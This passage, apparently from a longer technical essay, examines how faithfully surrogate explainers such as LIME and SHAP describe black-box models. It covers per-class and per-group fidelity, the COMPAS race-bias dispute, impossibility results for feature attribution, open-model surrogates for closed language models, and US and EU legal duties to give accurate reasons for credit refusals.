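| Average of the two classes | 50% | 83% |

A lender that chose by overall fidelity would pick the useless surrogate. Overall fidelity is 0.9 times the fidelity on approvals plus 0.1 times the fidelity on refusals, so fidelity on refusals can fall from 100% to zero while overall fidelity drops by only ten percentage points. The lender should therefore report fidelity separately for each class. *DeforestVis* (2023) warns that overall accuracy and R² may be inadequate for imbalanced data, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, notes that Moradi and Samwald calculate fidelity per class for this reason.

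The per-class figures still don't show how often a surrogate's refusals match the model's. The second surrogate refuses 206 people, of whom the model refuses 80 and approves 126. Someone who took the surrogate's conditions for refusal to be the model's would be wrong about 61% of the people who met them. The lender should report this figure too.

Comparing the surrogate with a trivial predictor also helps. With approval written as 1 and refusal as 0, the surrogate that always approves has an R² of 1 − 100/90, or −0.11, which means it does worse than predicting the model's average output every time. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) generalises this into a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's squared error to that of any stated reference predictor. If the reference always approves, a surrogate that does the same scores zero.

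### Fidelity by region and by group

An average over regions can mislead in the same way as an average over classes. As Burger writes it, the overall error is

D = sum over k of [ share of test cases in region k × error in region k ]

so a small region hardly affects the total, even if it is the one immediately around the applicant.

To measure the effect, Burger trained a neural network on two-dimensional synthetic data and chose 50 points where its output was close to 0.5. For each point, Burger drew variants from a bell curve, fitted a logistic regression to the network's decisions on 3,000 of them and tested it on another 4,500. The mean squared error was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.1094 within a distance of 0.3 of the point being explained, equivalent to typical misses of 23 and 33 percentage points. The regression's skill relative to a constant prediction was 0.742 overall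 but only 0.258 nearby. Just 4% of variants land within 0.3 of the centre, so the overall average mostly reflects variants farther away. The design makes large gaps more likely, because every point was on the decision boundary and the fit did not use LIME's closeness weights, but a small change matters most for applicants near that boundary.

The test cases may describe people who could not exist. On census records, Burger found that 73% of variants drawn from a bell curve broke a physical constraint, such as by having negative capital gains. Preserving the correlations between features made no difference. Fidelity on such variants partly measures agreement about impossible applicants, so a lender should also test the surrogate on real records.

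Fidelity can also differ between groups of people. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested four explainers on two kinds of black box, using data on income, bar exams, intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups defined by sex or race, and was up to 21% lower for a disadvantaged group than the average over everyone. Rebalancing the groups when training the explainer narrowed the gaps in some cases but did not remove them.

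Such gaps can hide discrimination. Suppose a model approves 80% of men and 60% of women, while its surrogate approves 76% of men and 70% of women. With equal numbers of men and women, fidelity could still be 93%, but a regulator who examined only the surrogate would see an approval gap of 6 points instead of 20. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the change in the gap always equals the difference between the surrogate's average errors for the two groups. Here the surrogate's approval rate is 4 points too low for men and 10 too high for women, so the gap changes by 14 points.

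### Must an explanation be wrong somewhere?

Part of Rudin's case against explained black boxes is that their explanations can't be completely faithful. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would equal the model, so a lender could use the explanation and discard the black box. An explanation that the lender still needs alongside its model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin concludes that nobody can then trust the explanations or the black box they describe.

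The claim that an explanation must be wrong somewhere applies to a surrogate of the whole model, but not to an explanation that covers only part of the model. For x₁·x₂, the only surrogate with an R² of 1 at every distance was the model itself. But "The model refuses everyone with four or more bad accounts" can be true without exception, even if it leaves every other refusal unexplained.

The second step, from disagreement in a tenth of cases to a general loss of trust, depends on whether anyone can tell which cases those are. A lender that has both f and g can run them on all 1,000 applicants, find the 100 mismatches, and refuse to use the surrogate's explanations for those people. A regulator with only a printed copy of the surrogate cannot do this, and neither can an applicant with only a letter, so any explanation they see might be one of the wrong ones. Even the lender's check covers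 only the inputs the lender runs, and a matching label does not prove that the surrogate used the same features as the model.

Rudin's last step, from distrusting the explanations to distrusting the black box, is weaker. However bad the surrogate is, the lender can still compare the model's predictions with actual repayments. But with a bad surrogate it can't check how the model reaches those predictions, which matters if the model might be using something unlawful.

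### Partial explanations that are exactly true

Zhong and colleagues, including Rudin, give an example of partial explanations with no errors. They trained a set of refusal rules on each of three credit datasets: 10,459 records from FICO, 1,000 German credit records, and 480 loan applications from the data-science website Kaggle. They kept a fifth of each dataset for testing. As their definition of faithfulness requires, each explanation of a refusal contained every condition of one rule that the applicant met, and sometimes extra conditions.

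They then treated each explanation as a prediction about other people. The model should also refuse anyone else who meets all the conditions in an explanation of a refusal. A false positive is a person who meets all the conditions but whom the model accepts.

| False positive rate | FICO | German credit | Kaggle loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations drawn from the rules | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LIME | 19.78% | 15.71% | 3.33% |

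The design guarantees the zeros on any dataset, because a person who meets a rule's conditions and some extra ones still meets the rule, so the model must refuse her. Even the version that added conditions at random scored 0%. The figures therefore confirm only that the method works as intended.

The comparison also puts LIME at a disadvantage. Zhong and colleagues say they had to "coerce" LIME into it by using its ability to express features as conditions, such as income below a certain amount. LIME's explanations are local, so they need not hold for everyone who meets the conditions. The 19.78% therefore measures what happens when someone reads a LIME explanation as a general rule, which an applicant could easily do. The Kaggle figure is also imprecise, because the test set had only 96 applicants and 3.33% can represent at most three of them.

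The experiment shows that an explanation can omit most of a model and still be true of everyone it covers. But the models in the experiment were already readable. With an opaque model, a lender could propose a similar rule and test it on a sample. If the model refused all 300 sampled applicants who met the rule's conditions, the lender could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such applicants were exceptions. Sampling more applicants would lower that limit but never bring it to zero.

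### When explainers disagree

Many explainers score each feature but don't produce a surrogate whose outputs the lender could compare with the model's. Developers often compare several explainers with one another instead. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

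The interviews led to six measures of agreement between explainers. For example, explainer A might rank an applicant's main features as missed payments (raises the risk), debt (raises it) and income (lowers it), while explainer B ranks them as missed payments (raises it), income (lowers it) and debt (lowers it).

| Measure | What it counts | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features on both lists | 3/3 |
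| Rank agreement | Share also in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share on both lists with the same direction | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and direction | 1/3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 2/3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orderings, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |

Two explainers can therefore agree completely on which features matter while giving opposite advice about debt.

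Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based explainers. On a neural network trained to predict COMPAS risk categories from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers gave negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which has 20 features. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole patches, but two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

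In a separate survey, people described how they resolve disagreements between explanations in their own work. The paper's widely repeated figure, that 86% use arbitrary rules of thumb or don't know what to do, comes from 14 people. Seven had personal rules for picking an explainer, five had no method, and two suggested measuring something such as fidelity. When shown conflicting explanations, participants often preferred the one that matched their intuition, which favors plausible explanations over faithful ones.

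Later studies also find disagreement, though its extent varies. On German credit data, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) finds that LIME shares only six of its top ten features with the SHAP explainers. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares rankings averaged over many borrowers in another credit dataset and finds that LIME and SHAP share eight of their top ten features, but LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranks eleventh for SHAP. The paper advises against averaging the LIME and SHAP rankings because the result would not be a consensus.

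LIME and SHAP measure different things, so some of this disagreement is not an error. They can even rank the same features in opposite orders. Take the linear model f = 2a + b, and an applicant whose a is exactly average and whose b is 3 above average. LIME's weights of 2 and 1 put a first, while SHAP's values of 0 and 3 put b first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement is informative only if the two methods share, among other things, a baseline and a way of varying the inputs. The lender should first decide what it wants to know, and then compare explainers that answer that question. Different answers from one explainer on repeated runs with the same settings are better evidence of a fault.

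*XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between explainers as a practical sign of a robust explanation, and finds that three explainers give similar patterns for features such as loan duration and credit amount. But two of the three were versions of SHAP, which estimate the same kind of quantity, so their agreement is little evidence that this quantity suits the lender's question.

### What feature scores cannot establish

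Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether someone who sees only the feature scores can tell how the model behaves near a case. For instance, an applicant might want to know whether more income would raise or lower her estimated risk. A test based on the scores has a sensitivity and a specificity, which are its chances of being right when the first answer is true and when the second is. They take each chance for the worst model in the class under consideration. Guessing at random gives a total of 1. They proved that

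sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

for every explainer that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A complete explainer's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. For a linear one, if the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

In a model with a single feature, income, completeness forces the score for income to equal f(x) minus the average output. If f(x) is 0.3 and the average is 0.5, the score is −0.2. The score would be the same whether the estimated risk was rising or falling with income at that point, as long as the outputs at distant incomes kept the average at 0.5. If the model behaved identically near the applicant but lower outputs elsewhere brought the average down to 0.1, the score would be +0.2, although nothing relevant to her had changed.

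The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The background data include some values outside the neighbourhood in question, which is almost always true.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and SHAP describes those correctly.
- The user knows nothing else about the model, and the test must work for every model in the class.

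The third is the most open to objection, because real networks are trained on real data and may not include the worst cases. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a simple family of polynomials, the sign of the score is wrong between a quarter and half of the time on average. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores could predict the effect of changing a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients, which the theorem doesn't cover because they aren't complete, sometimes did much better on tables but not on images.

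*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents another impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It addresses the problem by scoring groups of features together.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. To find out whether a model responds to a feature, a developer can vary the feature at random n times and see whether the output ever changes by more than ε. This test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability of at least

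1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the range of the change and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With an L of 1, a range of 5% and a threshold of 1%, five queries detect an effect 92% of the time. For ten features varied together, the same reliability takes roughly 20,000 queries. So a lender can cheaply check one specific claim, such as whether clearing a missed payment would help, but an exhaustive search over many features quickly becomes expensive. The applicant usually can't query the model at all.

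### When a local explanation is informative

An applicant who cannot query the model has to infer what she can from the explanation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026, first posted in 2025) defines when this is possible. The applicant first narrows the models she considers possible to those that give her the prediction she received, then to those that would also give her the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the second step rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other cases. If every pattern remains possible, she has learned nothing about what the model predicts for anyone else, or what it would predict for her if her details changed.

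| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable models | Models whose gradient is limited in size and cannot change quickly |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees up to a known depth |
| Rule with some exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a known depth |
| Rule with no exceptions | – | Trees of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | Trees of any depth, continuous models | Trees up to a known depth |
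| Closest possible counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth, continuous models |

Suppose the lender tells an applicant that she would have qualified with $5,000 less debt. If the model could be arbitrarily complicated, it might approve her with $5,000 less debt and refuse her with $5,100 less. If she knows the model is a shallow tree, she knows there is a limit to how often its decision can switch as her debt falls. With a guarantee that no smaller change would have worked, she would also know that the model refuses every case closer to her own. But practical counterfactual methods search by trial and error and usually cannot give that guarantee.

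The table is also relevant to the reply to Rudin. A rule with no exceptions remains informative however complicated the tree is, but a rule that holds 99% of the time doesn't, because a complicated enough tree can fit any outputs on any finite sample into the remaining 1%. A lender can verify that a rule has no exceptions by inspecting a readable model, but not just by sampling from an opaque one. Günther and colleagues proved that giving the applicant any finite number of additional explanations of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. They propose also telling her something about the model, such as its maximum depth or how fast its output can change.

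These results apply to tabular data and assume the explanations are calculated exactly, so a better algorithm would not avoid them. However, the standard is strict, because an explanation counts as informative only if it lets the applicant rule something out with certainty. Someone who accepts high probability might still learn from an explanation that is uninformative under the theorem. Günther and colleagues leave that case to future work.

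## When a surrogate gives the same answers for different reasons

A surrogate can match a model's answers by relying on a correlated feature that the model never uses, as the surrogate that rejected applicants by district did. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, an American risk score for defendants. Reporters imitated the score with a statistical model that included race, and researchers have argued ever since about what that model showed.

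### How correlation produces agreement

Suppose a court's model, f, flags every defendant with more than three prior offences. Groups A and B have 1,000 members each, and 800 people in A and 200 in B have more than three. An analyst who can see the flags but not the criminal records fits a surrogate, g, using group membership alone. The closest fit flags everyone in A and nobody in B.

| | f flags | g flags | f and g agree on |
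|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Group B | 200 | 0 | 800 |

The surrogate g matches the model f on 1,600 of 2,000 people, a fidelity of 80%, but the two have no input in common. Across all 2,000 people, changing the recorded group while holding prior offences fixed never changes f's output and always changes g's. For example, f still flags a member of A with five prior offences after the group is changed, but g no longer does. Cutting someone's offences from five to two changes f's output but not g's.

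If a share p of group A and 1 − p of group B have more than three offences, and p is above one half, the surrogate's fidelity is p. Fidelity would rise to 95% in a place where the groups differed more, even though f would be the same rule. Fidelity here measures how much the groups differ and gives no information about how f works.

Adding criminal records to the surrogate helps only if they come in the right form. Suppose the analyst learns whether each person has any prior offence, which 900 people in A and 400 in B do. Of these, f flags 800 in A (89%) and 200 in B (50%). Even after controlling for criminal record this way, the analyst finds a gap of 39 percentage points between the groups. The gap would disappear if the analyst used the exact number of offences.

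### The COMPAS dispute

The dispute began in May 2016 with ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, a news investigation of the COMPAS score. Northpointe, which sold the score, had given the reporters the basics of its formula but not the calculations. ProPublica wrote that race "is not one of the questions" used to produce the score.

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters obtained the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. They then ran a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants to predict who would get a medium or high score instead of a low one. The predictors were race, age, sex, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person went on to reoffend.

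The regression's weight for black defendants was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher score by e^0.477, or 1.61. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, facing a felony charge, who did not reoffend, the regression gives a 17.9% chance of a higher score. For a black man who otherwise matches him, it gives 25.9%. ProPublica's statement that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than comparable white defendants comes from the ratio of these two probabilities, about 1.45.

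Rudin treats ProPublica's regression as a surrogate for COMPAS and objects that it doesn't show what COMPAS computes. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate that uses race can predict COMPAS scores well even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history. She credits criminologists with identifying this flaw. Their rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluded that ProPublica had failed to show that COMPAS itself was racially biased.

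ProPublica had described its aim more modestly. When Northpointe complained that the regression was misspecified, ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that it was looking for "a possible relationship between race and receiving a high score" after controlling for other variables. Such a relationship can exist whatever COMPAS computes. But ProPublica also wrote that black defendants' higher odds "cannot be explained by these other factors", a stronger claim that holds only if the regression represents those factors correctly. The analyst who knew only whether defendants had any prior offences could have made the same claim about f, and would have been wrong.

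In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) looked for evidence that the regression had misrepresented age. According to its documentation, COMPAS adds up several weighted subscales and subtracts amounts proportional to the defendant's age and age at first arrest. If the documentation is right, a chart of raw scores against age should have a straight lower edge, formed by people with no criminal history and the lowest value on every other subscale. The edge was curved. Rudin and colleagues estimate that each extra year lowers the general score by 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.032 from there to 50, and by 0.021 after that.

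They then subtracted this age curve from the scores and trained several kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race. For boosted decision trees, the typical error was 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it. For every imitation of COMPAS that used race, they could find one almost as accurate that did not.

Rudin and colleagues describe ProPublica's regression as linear in age, but ProPublica's published table sorts defendants into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. A modified form of the objection still works. On the estimated curve, a 26-year-old scores about 0.7 points higher than a 44-year-old because of age alone, yet both fall in the same band. If the black defendants within a band were younger on average, the regression would attribute some of the effect of their age to their race.

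The finding that race adds little is also weaker than it looks, because Rudin and colleagues had none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse. They expected these subscales to be highly correlated with race, and COMPAS could rely heavily on them. A model that imitates COMPAS well, with or without race as an input, doesn't prove whether COMPAS uses race-related information. Rudin and colleagues accept that nobody outside the company can verify their hypotheses. They also mention a more cautious approach by Fisher and colleagues, who considered all the models that imitate COMPAS closely and looked for the ones that depend most and least on race.

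### What the unequal error rates establish

ProPublica's other main finding needs no surrogate, because it compares the scores with what the defendants later did.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those who did not reoffend who had a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those who did reoffend who had a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

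Rudin's objection to the regression doesn't affect these figures, but an error in the data does. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's dataset put the two-year reoffending rate at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The error also affects the last row of the table, but it has little effect on the first two, which give the false positive and false negative rates. When the reporters counted only high scores as a warning, the gap in false positives grew to about three to one.

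Among people in Broward County who did not reoffend, black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have had a score that marked them as a risk. The burden of the score's mistakes therefore differed by race, but this doesn't reveal the cause, because a rule that ignores race can produce the same pattern. In a hypothetical example using f, which flags people with more than three prior offences, 60% of the people flagged in each group reoffend, as do 30% of the others. In group A, f flags 320 of the 460 people who do not reoffend, or 70%. In group B, it flags 80 of the 640 who do not reoffend, or 13%.

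In that example, a flagged person has a 60% chance of reoffending in either group. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* defended COMPAS on similar grounds, which it calls predictive parity, and the last row of the table gives it some support. Rudin and colleagues add that a model using only age would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. They offer this as a criticism of the measure, but someone who thinks wrong flags should burden both groups equally could also take it as a criticism of scoring people by age. Even a faithful explanation of f cannot settle who is right.

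### Telling the cases apart

The easiest test is to compare the surrogate's features with the model's actual inputs. If f never receives group membership, an explanation that cites it is wrong about what f computes. When the model is secret, even its list of inputs can be in dispute. Rudin says that COMPAS requires more than 130 factors. Equivant, the renamed company behind COMPAS, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 questionnaire items do not enter the risk score. The documentation seems to support this objection, since the subscales that Rudin and colleagues list for each score contain 26 items between them, plus the two ages.

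An analyst who can query the model can also change one feature, hold the others fixed, and see whether the output changes. This test separated f from g. Secrecy prevents it, which sometimes seriously harms the person concerned. Rudin and colleagues describe Glenn Rodríguez, who was refused parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. He found the error but could not show that it had affected his score. Showing that would have required correcting the one answer and running the calculation again.

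Both tests can miss indirect discrimination. In *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, Tenev (2024) added a simulated bias against an ethnic group to real mortgage decisions. A gradient boosting model trained on the altered decisions reproduced the bias even though ethnicity was not among its inputs. Checking the input list would not reveal this bias, and changing an applicant's ethnicity would not affect the model's output. Even an accurate explainer would not mention ethnicity. Testing for this kind of bias means comparing outcomes between groups, as ProPublica did, and then finding which inputs account for the difference.

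A developer can test the explainer instead of the model by planting a known rule. The developer writes or trains a model whose reasons are known in advance, such as the rule about three prior offences, runs the explainer on records where group and offences are correlated, and checks which of the two appears in the explanation. A surrogate fitted to real records that lack the exact number of offences will fail. LIME is likely to pass if it has both features, because it varies each of them separately, which breaks the correlation between them. Artificial variants have this advantage, but Burger found impossible applicants among them.

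Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because an explainer that passes may still not work on a real model with more complicated reasons. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* cites a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues in which explainers produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models, which had no learned reasons to explain.

### Explaining a closed model with an open one

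Many companies let customers query a language model but not inspect it. Researchers who want to study such a model's internals sometimes study an open model instead and assume that the findings carry over. The open model then acts as a surrogate, although nobody fitted it to the closed one. Similar performance is not enough to justify that assumption. For instance, Rudin's three-rule list has about the same error rates as COMPAS, but that is no evidence that COMPAS follows those rules.

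*Surrogate Fidelity* measured how far the assumption holds on classification tasks for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Overall, the models agreed substantially more on the answers than on which parts of the input mattered. The gap narrowed when the comparison was limited to questions with the same correct answer, and it reversed where both models were right. High overall agreement between two models therefore partly reflects that both answer correctly, and is poor evidence that they reach their answers in the same way.

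Attention patterns were very similar across models, but they only weakly predicted which parts of the input changed the output when removed. A researcher could therefore correctly infer a closed model's attention pattern from several open models and still not learn what drives its answer. If the provider's interface returns probabilities for the possible answers, the researcher can test the closed model directly by removing parts of the input, and needs an open stand-in only for questions about internals.

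Explanations can transfer between closely related models. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) made LIME explanations of one language model and measured how well they predicted another's behaviour on high-school computer science questions. These are the results when the target was a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (the fitted numbers in a model):

| Model that LIME explained | Accuracy in predicting Qwen 32B |
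|---|---|
| Qwen 32B itself | 88.9% |
| Qwen 72B | 83.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 81.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3B | 75.1% |
| Llama 8B | 71.9% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 70.3% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 61.5% |

Explaining a model less than a quarter of the target's size, instead of the target itself, lowered prediction accuracy by under eight percentage points, which may be acceptable when the target is expensive to query. Llama 8B did worse than the slightly smaller Qwen 7B, so family seems to matter as well as size, although the margins of error are three to five points and the table covers only one school subject. A larger surrogate doesn't help if the target is tiny. Explanations of Qwen 72B predicted the smallest Qwen model with only 60.2% accuracy.

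Anyone who wants to use a surrogate should run this check on their own task. It takes a modest number of queries to the closed model, and without it they can't know whether their surrogate and the closed model resemble the pairs at the top of the table or those at the bottom.

### Can a false model give real understanding?

Some philosophers think critics of surrogates ask for too much. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies to what the paper calls the rationalization objection. According to this objection, a surrogate such as LIME's computes a different function from the model and sometimes gives different outputs, so it probably provides no significant understanding of the model. Babic and colleagues put it more harshly, calling what users gain "ersatz understanding".

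Fleisher accepts the two facts but denies that the conclusion follows, because scientific models have the same defects. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats a gas as molecules that take up almost no space and never attract one another. No such gas exists. The van der Waals equation corrects for this and is more accurate, but students who learn the simpler law still understand why a heated gas in a sealed container pushes harder on the walls. A standard account of why vampire bats share blood with neighbours that failed to feed is even less realistic, since it assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually.

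On Fleisher's account, a person understands why something happened if they can grasp and use information about the relevant causal patterns. A causal pattern is a regularity in how one thing changes when another does. False assumptions can help people grasp these patterns by making a model simple enough to follow, marking what makes no difference, or removing other influences that would obscure the pattern. Fleisher argues that LIME's surrogates do all three. They are linear, they give unimportant features a weight of zero, and they ignore large changes to the input to describe the small ones an applicant might make.

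The surrogate that uses only group membership has the same virtues. It is extremely simple, gives prior offences no weight, and concentrates on a single pattern. Fleisher concedes that a mistake can also make a model simpler, and offers these features only as evidence that a successful model is an idealization. But Fleisher's account also gives a good reason to reject the group surrogate, which describes no causal pattern in f because changing the group does not change f's output. A gas law is justified by predicting what happens when someone heats the gas. By the same standard, a surrogate is justified by predicting what f does when someone changes an input, so Fleisher's argument defends only the surrogates that pass this intervention test.

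The comparison with the gas law is also too favorable to explainers, because physicists know when the law breaks down, while someone who receives a LIME explanation usually doesn't know how far from their own case it holds. Fleisher acknowledges that explainers often disagree and that well-supported explanations may be rare at present, but claims that nothing rules them out in principle.

Others also see a resemblance to scientific models but draw different lessons from it. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) presents this resemblance as a strength, because such models can provide objective understanding even where traditional notions of explanation don't apply. Fleisher says that Mittelstadt and colleagues see it as a reason to doubt most explainers, except counterfactuals.

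### Helping doctors without describing the model

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* argues that an explanation may be worth having because of what a doctor can do with it, even if it does not reproduce the model's reasoning. The paper's best evidence is a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, who asked radiologists to look for lung lesions in chest X-rays with a model's help. Radiologists who also saw a heatmap of the regions behind the model's output were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the output alone. They were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

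This is a real benefit, but it does not show that the heatmap was faithful. A heatmap that points a radiologist to the right part of the lung can help whether or not the network relied on that part, much as Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlights helped users without describing the model. The radiologist can judge the marked area independently, whereas an applicant or a defendant who receives a false reason has nothing comparable to examine.

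The results also vary. The paper itself cites studies in which explanations made teams of people and models perform worse than without them, made people defer to the machine more, or produced as much trust when they contained no information as when they did. It suggests remedies such as making doctors record their own judgement before they see the model's. It makes sense for a hospital to test a particular explainer with its own staff, both on cases where the model is right and on cases where it is wrong.

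Another part of the defence is that experts' explanations often don't match the process that produced their judgements, and patients rely on them anyway, so the paper asks why explainers should meet a higher standard. One answer is that the mismatch is a weakness in experts too, and hospitals compensate for it with second opinions and records of results. The paper's own footnote gives another answer, with the example of a manager who rejects a proposal and cites a lack of money, when the real reason is fear for the manager's own position. Lack of money may be a good justification, but anyone who finds the money will waste the effort, because the decision won't change.

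The paper has a stronger argument when it cites people's ability to predict a model. In a 2021 study by Wang and Yin, explanations helped users better predict how the output would change when the input changed. This is close to the intervention test, except that people carry it out instead of software, and the group surrogate would fail it.

### From the model to the world

Scientists often train a network to predict a phenomenon, use an explainer to find which features it relies on, and hope to learn from those features how the phenomenon works. Oh and Jin argue that this last inference fails even when the model is perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful. Reliability measures how well the model's outputs match what happened, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model. Neither tests the mechanism that produced the outcomes. Just as the surrogate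 g can match f's outputs for different reasons, a model can predict what happens in the world without sharing the mechanism behind it.

Suppose a model f predicts arrests well, and an explainer correctly shows that f counts prior offences. People with long records may commit more crimes, or the police may watch them more closely. The model would predict equally well in either case, and the explanation would be equally faithful.

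Oh and Jin consider a reply from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results. On this view, tracking the world accurately might be enough. They agree that it justifies trusting a prediction, but not making a claim about mechanism. They would let scientists treat an explanation as a hypothesis about how the phenomenon might work if outside evidence or theory makes it worth investigating. Experiments on the phenomenon itself could then test it.

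The argument seems right, but perhaps few people would dispute it. Oh and Jin themselves say that a scientist would check the literature and do follow-up work before publishing a claim about mechanism, rather than rely on a faithful explanation alone. They leave open what corroboration would be enough, which is what such a scientist would most want to know. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a more widespread problem. It argues that developers market explainers for real-world decisions, and that presenting patterns inside a model as explanations of the world brings the field close to pseudo-science.

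None of this counts against using an explainer to tell an applicant why a model refused her, since her question is about the model.

### Reasons that the law requires

An owner who chooses the surrogate can choose one that makes the model look fair. Credit law limits this by requiring that stated reasons be true. Fleisher argues for the same requirement on ethical grounds. If a lender tells an applicant that her income was too low when the real reason was something else, he argues, the lender has failed to respect her right to an explanation.

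In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, and its official commentary require those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. A surrogate that cites an applicant's district when the model used her income would put a false reason in the refusal letter, however high its fidelity.

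The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 states that an algorithm's complexity does not excuse lenders from giving specific reasons. It also states that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the explanations. Circular 2023-03 adds that a lender may not tick the nearest item on the Bureau's sample form if that item does not reflect the real reason.

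Neither circular is a safe basis for compliance any longer. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, one of 67 documents the Bureau withdrew that day. The 2023 circular appears to have been withdrawn too, since *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a summary by the law firm WBK, reports the withdrawal of multiple guidance items on refusal notices for decisions by AI or complex credit models. The Bureau has told its staff not to enforce or rely on the withdrawn guidance, but the notice quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* says the withdrawal is "not necessarily final".

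The withdrawal removed the Bureau's interpretation but left the Act and Regulation B in place. Lenders must still give applicants accurate reasons, and NCLC (2025), a guide for consumer lawyers, explains how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court. But lenders no longer have an official statement of how the duty applies to an explainer.

European law has become clearer since Rudin wrote, when it was uncertain whether an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The Court of Justice's judgment of February 2025 in case C-203/22, the Austrian mobile-phone dispute, requires the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. An explanation built on features that the model never used could hardly meet that standard. The Court did not prescribe a method, but it said that handing over a complex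 formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company could tell the person the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. The company can check this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, against its own model before it writes to the customer.

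## Training a neural network to be the explainer

LIME and Kernel SHAP send the model thousands of altered inputs to explain one decision, and they repeat this for every applicant. A learned explainer is a neural network that does most of this computation in advance, while it is trained on many cases. It then explains a new case in one forward pass, a single run from input to output. This saves a great deal of time, but the explainer becomes as hard to understand as the model. Some popular designs can also learn to encode the model's answer in the explanation instead of giving reasons for it.

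### What the speed is worth

Exact SHAP values require the model's average output for every possible set of known features. Twelve features have 4,096 such sets, and 58 features have about 3 × 10¹⁷, so practical methods only sample them. Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient XAI Techniques*, report that SHAP takes around 27 seconds to explain one image of 32 by 32 pixels. They also compare three methods on census records with 13 features:

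| Method | Seconds per person | Error | Time for a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP with 4,000 samples | 0.987 | 0.0021 | 11 days |
| SHEAR, a faster sampling method | 0.0141 | 0.0019 | 4 hours |
| CoRTX, a learned explainer | 0.00015 | 0.007 | 2.5 minutes |

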